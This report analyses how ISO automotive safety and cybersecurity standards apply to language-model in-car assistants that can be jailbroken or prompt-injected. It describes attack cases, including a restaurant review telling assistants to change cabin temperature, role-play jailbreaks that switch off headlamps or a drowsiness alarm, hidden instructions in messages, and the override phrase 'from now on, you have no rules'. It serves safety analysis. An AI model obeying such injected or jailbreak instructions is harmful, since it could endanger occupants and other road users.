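# Automotive safety standards and in-car language assistants that can be manipulated

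## In-car assistants and the three safety standards that apply to cars

An in-car assistant is a program that lets people in a vehicle ask questions or operate equipment by speaking. Cars have had voice control for decades, but older systems recognized only a fixed list of phrases, which drivers had to learn. In the last few years, carmakers have begun to use large language models instead, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A driver can now say "my hands are freezing" to turn on the steering wheel heater, without knowing what the menu calls it.

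Language models make in-car assistants more convenient but less predictable. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026), a catalogue of 129 risks in driving assistants, contrasts the fixed templates of older voice systems with the free-form answers of language models. Those answers can contain invented facts or get a country's traffic law wrong, and a malicious passenger may be able to manipulate them with carefully chosen words. If the assistant only talks, it can cause harm only through the driver, who might take bad advice or stop watching the road. If it can also operate the wipers, lamps or windows, a wrong output can make the car do the wrong thing. The car industry has long-established procedures for keeping electronics from hurting people, but it designed them for components that could not be manipulated through language.

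### From a spoken sentence to a moving part

Suppose the driver says "I can't see out of the front". Makers differ in the details, but in a typical design the sentence travels like this:

1. Microphones in the cabin pick up the sound, usually after a wake phrase or the press of a button.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. Some newer models skip this step and process the sound directly.
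3. The assistant's software adds the text to a longer document. This also holds the maker's standing instructions, the conversation so far, some facts about the vehicle such as its speed, and a list of the functions on offer with the settings each accepts. The whole document goes to the language model, which may run on a computer in the car or in a data centre.
4. The model generates either words for the car to speak or a tool call, a structured instruction that asks vehicle software to do something. Here it might be `defrost(zone="front", level="high")`.
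5. Conventional vehicle software receives the tool call and translates it into a message on the car's internal network. A maker can put an enforcement layer at this point: software independent of the language model that checks each call against fixed rules before anything moves or switches.
6. The control unit responsible for the equipment receives the message and drives the actuator, in this case a fan and a heating element. A report of the result goes back to the model, which produces a sentence such as "I've turned on the defroster".

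The model can act on the car only through the tool call, which depends on the whole document from step 3, including the parts that neither the maker nor the driver wrote. Markers in the document separate the maker's instructions from the driver's words and from fetched material, and the model is trained to give the maker's instructions priority. Because this is only a learned tendency, the model could still follow an instruction from a web page or ignore one from the maker.

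Outside material can enter at two of these steps. In step 1, the microphones pick up whoever is in the car, and also the radio, a phone on loudspeaker or a person standing at an open window. In step 3, an assistant that reads out messages, looks up calendar entries or searches the web copies strangers' text into the document. Production cars already do some of this. Mercedes-Benz advertises an assistant that draws on knowledge gathered from the internet and keeps a short-term memory of the conversation. The trade magazine R&D World gives the example of a driver who asks the same assistant for a restaurant and then asks about its reviews, which anyone can write.

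### What the assistants on sale can operate

In about a year, the chatbot in Tesla's cars went from only talking to also taking actions. Fortune (2025) reported that all new Teslas had come with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, since 12 July of that year, and that Grok could not control any vehicle function. An older, separate voice system handled those. The *Voice Commands* page of Tesla's owner's manual lists climate settings and windscreen wiper speed among the things a spoken command can change, and passengers can give such commands too. Digital Citizen's *What Is Grok in Tesla and How Does It Work* reports that drivers sometimes had to switch between the two systems mid-journey, and that Grok at times claimed it could adjust the seats or the climate when it could not. In June 2026 Grok was still an assistant for conversation and navigation, separate from the software that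 drives the car, according to Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026).

The July software update let Grok operate vehicle hardware for the first time, according to Basenor's *Tesla 2026.26 Summer Update* (2026), a second-hand account from a seller of Tesla accessories. If this is right, some cars that left the factory with an assistant that could only talk now have one that can also operate hardware. Tech Times noted that a single over-the-air update can also replace the model behind the assistant across a fleet of millions. A safety assessment done before a car is sold is therefore weak evidence about the safety of an assistant installed later.

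Mercedes-Benz's assistant combined conversation with control of the car from the start. Mercedes-Benz's *The new MBUX generation and the MBUX Virtual Assistant* (2026) presents MBUX, the company's screen and voice system, as the first in a car to integrate several AI agents. The models come from Google and Microsoft. The Australian motoring site carsales reported that occupants of the new CLA saloon can change the temperature with remarks such as "I'm too cold". R&D World says the assistant controls cabin functions and navigation "as one system" and is built into the car's operating system. In April, Mercedes-Benz (2026) announced a partnership with Liquid AI to run smaller models in North American vehicles without the cloud. These would tie voice control more closely to vehicle functions, and Mercedes-Benz was aiming for a first production use in the second half of 2026.

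The position at other makers is less clear. Kumar and colleagues report that BMW is adding large-model capabilities to its voice assistant, that Renault is bringing ChatGPT into its cars through a partnership with OpenAI, and that General Motors and Volkswagen are working on generative AI for infotainment, diagnostics and interaction with the driver. This shows that language models are spreading through the industry, but not which functions each model may operate. The Tesla case is a reason not to guess, because a car can have a chatbot and voice-controlled wipers without any connection between them. Chinese brands seem to have been early. A reviewer for InsideEVs who had tried several assistants in Chinese electric cars called the Mercedes system the first in the West to feel on a par with them, though this is a judgement about quality and doesn't show which functions the assistants can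 operate.

### Jailbreak, prompt injection and plain misunderstanding

Manipulation means any input that gets the assistant to act against its maker's rules. In a jailbreak, the person talking to the assistant supplies that input. For example, a maker might instruct its assistant not to promote rival brands. A passenger could then say that the family is rehearsing a play and ask the assistant to act as a salesman at a rival dealership, and the assistant might enthusiastically promote the rival's cars.

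In a prompt injection, the assistant takes in text or sound from a third party and treats it as an instruction. For example, a driver might ask for a summary of a restaurant's reviews, one of which says that any assistant reading it should set the cabin to 26 degrees. The injection succeeds if the assistant changes the setting. The driver has done nothing unusual and may never find out why the temperature changed.

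An assistant can misunderstand a request without anyone trying to trick it. For example, a driver on a dark road might say "kill the lights", meaning the reading lamps, and the assistant might request that the headlamps be turned off. Grok's claims about the seats were also ordinary errors, since the users had not tricked it into making them.

The tool call that reaches the vehicle software can be identical in all these cases. A request to switch off the headlamps looks the same whether it began with a mumbled word, a bored teenager in the back seat or a line in a web page. But the safety standards cover different causes, so which one applies depends on how the request came about.

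### How the standards divide the work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all three standards, one of them jointly with SAE, an association of vehicle engineers. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers functional safety. It deals with malfunctions, such as a memory chip that fails or a programming mistake that makes a control unit send the wrong message. Engineers work out how a malfunction could affect the whole vehicle, give each hazardous event a risk class (the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL), and derive hardware and software requirements from it. Engineers using this method assume that the system would be safe if it did what its designers intended.

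ISO 21448 covers what that assumption leaves out. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but has a gap in its specification or limits to its abilities. A typical case is a camera that fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun, although nothing in it has broken. In the standard's terms, the camera's limit is a functional insufficiency and the low sun is a triggering condition. ISO (2022) notes in the introduction that such problems are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. An assistant that misreads "kill the lights" fits this pattern well enough, with the ambiguous phrase as the triggering condition.

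ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021) sets out engineering requirements for managing a vehicle's cybersecurity risk from concept to scrapping. Its counterpart to hazard analysis is a threat analysis, in which engineers ask what an attacker might want to do to the car and how they could do it.

The introduction to ISO 21448 divides the possible causes of a hazardous event among these standards and a few others. The main entries are below, each with a hypothetical example involving an in-car assistant.

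| Cause | Example | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault in electronics or software | A damaged memory cell turns "dim" into "off" | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency, including that of AI algorithms | The assistant picks the wrong lamps | ISO 21448 |
| Poor design of the interface with the driver | A long spoken answer absorbs the driver at a junction | ISO 21448, with a European statement of principles on such interfaces |
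| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | The driver relies on the assistant to judge whether it is safe to overtake | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attack on a security vulnerability | An intruder breaks into the maker's server and sends commands | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The table has no separate row for manipulation by language. Prompt injection resembles an attack and jailbreaking resembles misuse, but ISO 21448 excludes both cybersecurity threats and deliberate violations of the intended use.

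A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with artificial intelligence. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. According to ISO (2024), it addresses the risk of undesired safety-related behaviour by the vehicle caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in its AI elements. It also covers those elements' interactions with AI outside the car. It should therefore suit language models, but it applies to "safety-related systems", so a carmaker that regards its assistant as a convenience feature can argue that the document does not cover it.

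### Revisions under way

All of these documents are changing, at very different speeds. ISO 26262 is furthest along. Its current edition dates from 2018, and the third has moved beyond drafting in committee. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 5, on hardware (ISO, 2026), and a ballot on Part 8, on supporting processes (ISO, 2026). Voting should close in early January 2027. A draft needs the approval of at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote, and the final draft must then clear the same threshold (ISO, 2026). The certification company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would be published in 2027, which still looks plausible. Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, is due to be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to the German standards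 body DIN's entry for *ISO/WD 26262-3* (2024).

The new edition will not apply to assistants already on the road, because the draft's scope text exempts systems that are in production or under development when the edition is published. Later alterations to those systems go through a shortened version of the process. An update that lets an existing assistant control more of the car would seem to be such an alteration.

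The revision of ISO 21448 is at a much earlier stage. ISO registered a new edition on 14 October 2025 (ISO, 2025) and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026 (ISO, 2026). A committee draft and two rounds of national voting normally follow. So far, the project's published scope is identical to that of the 2022 edition, including the exclusions.

The work on AI has changed course during 2026. In February, ISO listed proposals for two new parts of PAS 8800, on definitions and on general requirements (ISO, 2026), but the second proposal was abandoned on 16 March (ISO, 2026). In June, a working group began a technical report on how to apply the existing specification to automotive cases, which DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). On 7 October, ISO registered Part 1, titled "AI Safety", as a full International Standard (ISO, 2026), along with Part 2,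 which is to define a safety lifecycle and requirements for any AI technology (ISO, 2026). ISO 21448 took a similar route, from a specification in 2019 to a standard in 2022.

The cybersecurity standard will take longest. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), who helps to lead the joint working group, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and last at least three years, so it is very unlikely to appear before 2029. Krzeszewski also reported that the group had decided to keep the current scope and to refer to other standards for systems outside the vehicle instead of covering them. If an assistant's language model runs in a data centre, the standard will therefore not cover the component most open to manipulation.

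## Does the wording of the standards cover a jailbreak?

The standards cover some jailbreaks but not others, often depending on the speaker's motive. The most relevant standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An assistant that people can talk into breaking its rules seems to involve both the foreseeable misuse and the AI weaknesses that the standard covers, but the standard also excludes many of these cases. A carmaker can also argue that it doesn't apply to assistants at all.

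### Whether ISO 21448 applies to an assistant

The argument that the standard doesn't cover a jailbreak starts from the scope clause. ISO restricts the standard to functions for which "proper situational awareness is essential to safety" and which get that awareness from complex sensors and processing algorithms. The clause specifically mentions emergency intervention systems, such as automatic braking, and driving automation from Level 1, where the system shares control of the car's motion with the driver, to Level 5, where it does all the driving. An assistant that turns on the defroster doesn't drive, and a cabin microphone would be an unusual example of a complex sensor. ISO also exempts functions of existing systems, such as airbags, that already have well-established test methods. A maker could claim the same exemption for lamps and wipers.

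A car can contain AI to which ISO 21448 doesn't apply. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance.

On the other side, the word "especially" comes before the list of driving systems in the scope clause, so the listed systems are only examples. The introduction refers to systems that sense the "external or internal vehicle environment", and an assistant listens inside the car. The scope also includes communication with a back office if it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to safety hazards. An assistant whose language model runs in a data centre fits that description fairly well. ISO also counts making the car more conspicuous "via lighting, signalling or gesturing" as part of the driving task, so an assistant that can switch off the headlamps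 controls a small part of driving, even in a car with no automation. As for the exemption, engineers have long experience of testing lamps but have done very little testing of a path from free-form speech to a lamp.

The argument for applying ISO 21448 seems stronger where the assistant can operate headlamps, wipers or the defroster. Switching these off safely requires situational awareness, because it depends on speed, darkness and weather. The argument is weak for an assistant that only chooses music. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) similarly links the use of ISO/PAS 8800 to whether the AI contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. Makers could also decide function by function whether to apply ISO 21448, but its text does not require them to.

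### From a triggering condition to harm

If the standard does apply, engineers have to trace how a situation could lead to injury. ISO provides a cause-and-effect model for this. Here it is for the driver on a dark road who says "kill the lights" and means the reading lamps:

1. **Triggering condition.** Something specific in the situation starts the system's reaction. Here it is the ambiguous phrase.
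2. **Functional insufficiency.** The triggering condition activates a weakness that was already there. It may be an insufficiency of specification: nobody wrote down what the assistant should do when a request fits two sets of lamps. Or it may be a performance insufficiency: the maker's instructions deal with the case, but the model still picks the wrong meaning.
3. **Output insufficiency.** If the weakness is in one component, the immediate result is a wrong output from that component. In this case, the model generates a tool call for the headlamps.
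4. **Hazardous behaviour.** The vehicle as a whole does something dangerous: its headlamps go out at speed.
5. **Hazard.** This behaviour creates a potential source of harm, a moving car whose driver cannot see the road.
6. **Harm.** The hazard coincides with a situation in which it can hurt someone, such as a bend with a cyclist on it, and the driver doesn't regain control in time.

A jailbreak that produces a forbidden tool call has only reached step 3. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO changed the definition of a hazard it had used in ISO 26262 so that it emphasizes dangerous behaviour by the whole vehicle. If an enforcement layer rejects the call, there is no hazard. ISO calls a weakness a single-point functional insufficiency if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point one if it does so only together with a weakness in another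 component. The same jailbreakable model would be a single-point insufficiency in a car without an enforcement layer and a multiple-point one in a car with a layer that checks headlamp commands.

Misuse can enter this chain at two steps. Direct misuse enters at step 1, because it can trigger the hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a driver activates a motorway function in a town, and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse enters at step 6, because it makes the danger harder to control or the injury worse, as when a driver falls asleep while the car steers itself or a passenger unbuckles the seat belt.

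Indirect misuse usually involves two functional insufficiencies. One causes the hazardous behaviour, and the other leaves the car unable to prevent or detect the misuse. ISO describes a car that steers wrongly while its monitoring camera fails to detect that the driver isn't watching. The camera's failure counts as an insufficiency even though it didn't cause the steering error. By the same reasoning, an assistant that a driver can persuade to mute a drowsiness alarm has a functional insufficiency, if this misuse is reasonably foreseeable.

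### Where misuse ends

ISO defines misuse as use that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. That wording alone would cover every jailbreak, but a note to the definition excludes "deliberate system alterations" and use with the intention to cause harm. The scope clause also excludes deliberate actions that "clearly violate the system's intended use" and calls them feature abuse, a term that is not among the 34 the standard defines.

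A deliberate action isn't necessarily feature abuse. People unbuckle seat belts on purpose, and ISO treats this as misuse. ISO also treats it as misuse when a driver activates an automated system outside the conditions in the user manual, whether or not the car could have prevented it. So a ban in the manual doesn't put an action outside the standard's scope either. If it did, a maker could exclude every jailbreak by adding a sentence to the terms of use.

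The answer depends on the word "clearly". On a narrow reading, it limits feature abuse to acts like hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects a hand. Talking to a system built to accept any spoken request is hardly comparable. On a wide reading, anyone who knows the rule and sets out to get round it is clearly violating the intended use, and most adults who jailbreak an assistant know they are getting round a rule. The text supports both readings, but the narrow one fits ISO's own examples better.

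It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as an "alteration". The definition of misuse excludes alterations to the system, which suggests changed hardware or software. A jailbreak changes neither; it only adds words to the text the model reads. But a note in the introduction excludes "intentional alterations made to the system's operation", which is broader. A successful prompt such as "from now on, you have no rules" may well change how the assistant operates for the rest of the conversation. The definition should probably carry more weight than the introduction, but a maker that wanted to exclude jailbreaks could quote the introduction.

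The rest of the standard gives engineers little help. Its clause on analysing misuse takes up about one page out of roughly 180. *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality*, which uses automatic emergency braking as its example, concludes that the standard lacks concrete guidance on validating misuse scenarios in practice. A braking system has only a few controls that people can misuse, so the lack of guidance must be a bigger problem for an assistant that accepts any sentence.

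### Six cases

The cybersecurity standard might cover cases that ISO 21448 does not. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines an attack as a set of "deliberate actions" that could compromise something worth protecting and so harm a road user. The table below applies the wording of both standards to six cases, on the assumption that ISO 21448 applies to the assistant.

| Case | Most natural standard | Main doubt |
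| --- | --- | --- |
| A driver uses an ambiguous phrase | ISO 21448 | The border with software faults under ISO 26262 |
| A child teases the assistant | ISO 21448, as direct misuse | Whether a child can clearly violate an intended use |
| A driver jailbreaks it for fun | ISO 21448 on the narrow reading, possibly none on the wide one | Whether this is feature abuse |
| A driver jailbreaks it to silence a safety warning | ISO 21448, as indirect misuse, or ISO/SAE 21434 | Whether this alters the system |
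| A passenger jailbreaks it to hurt someone | ISO/SAE 21434 | Whether persuasion exploits a vulnerability |
| A received message contains a hidden instruction | ISO/SAE 21434 | Which parts of the system the standard covers |

A driver who gives an ambiguous command is using the assistant as its maker intended, so this isn't misuse. It is less clear whether ISO 26262 applies, because ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be interpreted as a systematic fault. A coding error that drops the word "reading" from "reading lights" is a fault. But if the model receives every word and still picks the wrong lamps, there is usually no faulty line of code, so ISO 21448 fits better.

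Suppose a child in the back seat discovers that the assistant accepts commands from anyone who claims to be the driver, and starts telling it to run the wipers. The maker didn't intend this use, but it is very easy to foresee. The child means no harm and doesn't alter the software. It doesn't matter that the child isn't the driver, because ISO's seat-belt example also involves a passenger. A child who has never heard of the intended use can hardly be in clear violation of it, even if someone objects that the child is deliberately breaking a rule.

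For fun, a driver persuades the assistant that they are putting on a light show together, and it turns off the headlamps while the car is moving. The driver might use the same words as the child, and the danger to a cyclist would be the same. On the wide reading, however, this is feature abuse, which ISO 21448 doesn't cover. The cybersecurity standard may not cover it either, because ISO/SAE describe the analysis as exploring what adversarial actors "with malicious intent" might do, and this driver has no such intent. But that phrase comes from an informational clause, and the formal definition of an attacker doesn't mention malice. A security team could therefore include the case or defend leaving it out.

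A driver who is tired of the drowsiness alarm tells the assistant that a technician is testing the car and needs the alarm off. This is a clear case of indirect misuse, since a drowsy driver without an alarm is less able to control any other problem. The driver wants quiet and doesn't intend to cause a crash. But the jailbreak has disabled a safety function, which looks much more like altering the system than the light show does.

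Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, give a reason to treat a jailbreak as a security matter. They note that an owner who attacks their own car seems to fall outside the cybersecurity standard, because it rates the impact on road users. This changes when the damage affects other people, for example when a safety monitor is disabled. But ISO/SAE list the vehicle owner as a road user, so under the standard's wording, harm to the owner alone would be enough for it to apply.

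ISO 21448 does not cover a passenger who manipulates the assistant with the intention of causing harm. The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 suggest that such a passenger has exploited a vulnerability, even if they only talked to the assistant. The standard defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit in an attack, and a weakness as any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", including a missing requirement. A sceptical engineer might reasonably object that a passenger who wants to cause a crash can simply grab the steering wheel, but this objection does not apply to a caller on loudspeaker or someone at an open window.

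**The hidden instruction** is the clearest attack of the six, because the driver only asked to hear a message. A model that runs in a data centre again complicates the answer. ISO/SAE allow engineers to consider back-end servers but leave them out of scope, so the standard covers only the vehicle software that receives the tool call.

### How a threat analysis would rate the attacks

When a case goes to the security team, they carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). As Breier and Hou describe it, engineers first identify what needs protection and how road users could be hurt if it were compromised. They rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, each from negligible to severe. Next they work out the paths an attacker could take and rate how feasible each one is, from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the maker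 decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

Impact is easier to rate than feasibility. Losing the headlamps at night would get a high safety impact rating whether a passenger or a message caused it. The feasibility rating is much less certain, because the standard gives three example methods but doesn't prescribe one. The simplest method is based only on how the attacker reaches the car. Feasibility is high for a network attack, medium for an attack from an adjacent network, low for a local attack and very low for a physical one. A hidden instruction in a message therefore rates high. A passenger has to be inside the car, so an analyst might classify speech in the cabin as physical access and rate it very low. The same sentence spoken by a caller over the loudspeaker would rate high, because it arrives through a network.

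The next method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scale for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

An attack's score is 8.22 × V × C × P × U, where V is how the attacker gets access, C is the complexity of the attack, P is the privileges it requires and U is whether a user has to do something. Breier and Hou show that a physical attack can never score above 0.91, because V is then 0.20 and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556. Any score up to 1.05 counts as very low, so every physical attack gets that rating. A jailbreak that works on the first try would be rated the same as one that almost never works, as long as the analyst classifies both as physical.

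The third method adds up points for the attacker's effort. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A passenger who has found a working jailbreak on a website needs less than a day of preparation (0 points), no expertise (0), no inside knowledge (0) and no special equipment (0). A moderate window of opportunity adds 4 points, so the total is 4 and the feasibility is high. For an impact one step below the maximum, the example risk matrix then gives a risk value of 4. If the analyst had used either of the other methods and classified the attack as physical, the risk value would have been 1.

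The points also depend on when the analyst does the rating. Suppose an expert (6 points) had needed up to six months (17) to discover this jailbreak. With the same window of opportunity, the total would have been 27 and the rating very low. Publishing the jailbreak would then immediately move it from the lowest rating to the highest, without any change to the car. Breier and Hou describe this effect for hardware attacks, but copying one of those still requires the equipment, whereas a published jailbreak only has to be read aloud. An update to the model can also stop a published jailbreak from working, so an assistant's existing rating can become too high as well as too low.

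A version of this analysis exists for language-model assistants, though not for cars. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapted ISO/SAE 21434 to assess threats to users of Google's Gemini assistants. It took the highest of the four impact ratings and averaged six likelihood factors, each scored from 0 to 3. Five of the factors resemble those in the points method, and the sixth is how much the user has to do for the attack to work. The sixth is a useful addition because the driver's part in an attack can be as routine as asking to hear new messages.

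On the scale used by Nassi and colleagues, a hypothetical message that switches off a car's headlamps might score 3 each for equipment, expertise, opportunity and preparation time, and 2 each for knowledge of the victim's address and user interaction. The average is 2.67, which means "very likely". If the outcome were life-threatening, the risk would be critical. Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Their work shows that engineers can carry out a TARA for prompt injection without inventing a new procedure, although the figures don't measure the risk in a car, because they depend on a scale the researchers designed and describe assistants on phones and the web.

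### Why a weakness can end up in two files or in none

Language models tend to follow instructions in material they were only supposed to read, and this single weakness can have an innocent or a malicious trigger. Suppose a friend at a campsite texts "turn your lights off, you're blinding everyone", but the driver hears the message an hour later on an unlit road, and the assistant turns the lights off. This belongs in the SOTIF file because there was no attacker, but it would belong in the cybersecurity file if a stranger had sent the same text to cause a crash.

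*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) has already applied the SOTIF process to deliberate attacks on a car's sensors, on the grounds that SOTIF's concept of a performance limitation suits this kind of question. For example, a car can't see through a blinded camera, whether the cause is the sun or an attacker's laser.

Keeping two separate files can lead to a poor remedy. The security team might install a filter for suspicious instructions, which would lower the team's feasibility rating but let the friend's ordinary text through. The SOTIF team would look for an acceptance criterion, perhaps a maximum number of incidents per hour, but an attacker can repeat a successful message at will. A check on the tool call would help with both causes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) argues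 more generally that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing without a consideration of the impact of security".

The more serious possibility is that no team analyses the weakness. If a driver jailbreaks the assistant for fun, the functional safety team can say that nothing malfunctioned, the SOTIF team can say that the driver abused the feature, and the security team can say that there was no malicious attacker. Each answer is defensible under the wording of the standards. The case would then also be missing from the cybersecurity risk assessment that UN Regulation No. 155 requires for type approval.

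A jailbreak is easier to leave out when the model runs in a data centre. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, and ISO/SAE 21434 excludes back-end servers. ISO 21448 covers communication with a back office, but not cybersecurity threats that arrive through it.

### Value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to dealing with the jailbreak itself, under the heading of value alignment. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, give its definition: the system behaves in keeping with human values and with "the expected human intent of the system". They list five methods that the document suggests and explain what each could mean for a language model:

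- **Adversarial testing** means trying to provoke harmful behaviour, either in the general model or in the assistant built from it. This is the method that deals most directly with jailbreaks.
- **An ethical framework** is a structured way to argue that the system is ethically acceptable. It might help a maker decide which requests to refuse, but it doesn't make the model refuse them.
- **Value specification** means telling the model how to behave, usually through standing instructions in plain text. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the model to ignore exactly these instructions.
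- **Reward modelling** means further training in which the model learns from human or AI judgements of its answers. It requires a lot of resources, and usually the company that developed the model does it.
- **Robustness testing** measures how well the model copes with variations in a well-defined task. Setting a temperature is such a task, but open conversation isn't.

A carmaker that buys its model from an AI company has limited access to the training, so it will mostly have to rely on tests and written instructions. Feakins and colleagues consider value specification untested in safety-critical settings until someone tests it in context, and repeat other researchers' comparison of such guardrails to "a fox guarding the henhouse". The definition also does not specify whose intent counts. If the driver wants the drowsiness alarm off, an assistant that obeys is aligned with the driver's intent.

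Feakins and colleagues count only a few brief sections on value alignment in the 172-page document. Going by the contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft, the section "Alignment of intention" takes up about a page of an annex that contains guidance and no requirements. The brevity is partly deliberate. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to achieve an acceptable risk. Part 2 of the planned successor will hold the general requirements, and ISO expects later parts to refine them for particular methods such as machine learning.

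More detail on alignment would not be enough, because ISO/PAS 8800 relies on the other standards to identify the danger. ISO leaves hazard analysis out of the document's scope and considers its guidance relevant where engineers can foreseeably assign safety requirements to the AI. If they have excluded the jailbreak as feature abuse, or decided that nothing the assistant controls could hurt anyone, they will have no safety requirement to assign, and the maker could skip even the adversarial testing.

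## Which assistant behaviours are hazards, and what ASIL they would receive

Engineers can assign a safety requirement to an assistant only after identifying a hazard. Under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a hazard requires the car's own equipment to do something dangerous. Much of what people mean when they call a chatbot unsafe isn't a hazard in this sense.

### Four things a manipulated assistant can do

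The behaviours that a maker would want to prevent fall into four groups:

- operating a vehicle function at the wrong moment, for example switching off the headlamps
- giving the driver false safety information, for example that a red warning light is harmless
- distracting or startling the driver, with a long answer at a junction or a sudden blast of music
- saying harmful things that have nothing to do with driving, such as racist abuse or instructions for making a weapon

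The definition clearly covers a wrongly operated vehicle function if someone could get hurt, but not a changed radio station. The car doesn't have to be moving, so a window that closes on a child's fingers in a car park is also a hazard.

Abusive language and weapon instructions are just as clearly outside the definition. The severity scale in ISO 26262 measures physical injuries, so an insult would get the lowest class. A weapon could injure someone, but the car's behaviour would not be the cause. A maker has other good reasons to stop its assistant from saying such things, but a hazard analysis does not cover them.

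False information and distraction are harder to place, because the driver comes between the assistant's words and any crash.

### Whether speech alone can be a hazard

Lane centring steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Suppose a driver asks whether lane centring is on, and a manipulated assistant says yes when it is off. The driver looks down at a phone, and the car drifts towards the next lane.

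The assistant's voice comes from the car's own equipment, just as a warning lamp does, and few engineers would blame the driver if a lamp showed that lane centring was on when it was off. One can still argue that the vehicle did not behave hazardously, because a car with lane centring off is supposed to go where the driver steers it, and the dashboard would have shown the true state.

ISO 21448 gives the second view some support. It states that mode confusion, in which the driver thinks a function is active when it isn't, "can directly lead to a hazard". But something that leads to a hazard isn't necessarily a hazard itself, and the standard lists poor interface design only among the causes of hazardous events.

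Two studies for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, differed on whether a driver's confusion about who is steering is part of a hazard or a possible trigger for one. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, counted it as part of a vehicle-level hazard, the improper transition of control between driver and car. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, first listed a similar hazard but then reclassified it as an event that could trigger other hazards, such as the car leaving its lane. They identified 22 possible triggers related to foreseeable misuse, grouped under the interface and the driver's recognition, judgement and action.

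The later treatment seems better for assistants. The hazard is that the car leaves its lane, and a false answer is one of several possible causes, so engineers can analyse the answer without first settling whether a sentence is vehicle behaviour. But they could overlook false answers if they start from a list of the equipment an assistant can operate, because an assistant that only talks operates none. They also need to go through the car's existing hazards and ask which of them a driver might cause, or fail to prevent, after hearing something false.

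Whether an assistant's statement is a hazard, and what ASIL it would receive, depends on how easily the driver can check it. A false statement about the car's own state is dangerous because the driver normally has no better source than the car. Wrongly telling the driver that it's safe to overtake is also bad, but the driver can check by looking at the road.

### What DriveSafe counts as a risk

The 129 risks in DriveSafe extend far beyond vehicle-level hazards. Kumar and colleagues sort them into four domains (technical, business, societal and ethical), then by category and failure mode. For example, "imprecise risk communication" is a societal risk in the category "equity and inclusion", under the failure mode "public confusion". The test prompt for this risk asks how safe self-driving cars are and encourages the model to give contradictory statements and ambiguous statistics. A model that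 complies may mislead people, but it doesn't make a car do anything.

Many other entries in the catalogue matter to a carmaker but aren't hazards as either standard defines them. They include privacy breaches, loss of market position, press coverage of dangerous advice and routes that ignore sustainability.

Many of the technical risks, such as invented facts, irrelevant search results and jailbreaks, are outside the definition for a different reason. They arise in or around the model, and a SOTIF analysis would class them as functional insufficiencies or triggering conditions, which come before the hazard in the causal chain. Only a few entries, such as conflicts over control and miscommunication between the assistant and other software, are close to the vehicle's behaviour. The catalogue is therefore more useful as a checklist of causes than as a list of hazards.

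Kumar and colleagues also tested whether language models recognize these risks. They wrote one scenario and one prompt for each risk, worded as a driver or passenger might naturally speak, and gave the prompts to six models. The right response was always to refuse or suggest something safer. Two reviewers labelled every answer, discussed their disagreements and labelled again. Their agreement after relabelling was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

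The refusal rates were mostly low. They ranged from 19 to 58 per cent for technical risks, 17 to 67 per cent for business risks, 0 to 86 per cent for societal risks and 10 to 50 per cent for ethical risks. Mistral Small refused less than 20 per cent of prompts in every domain.

These figures are weak evidence about the assistants now on sale. Most of the six models were small ones from 2024. The test also seems to have used about 60 prompts rather than 129, because all but one of the 24 percentages match whole numbers of refusals out of 31, 12, 7 and 10 prompts in the four domains. If so, the highest rate in the societal domain would be six refusals out of seven. Kumar and colleagues say they wanted to check the prompts, not rank the models.

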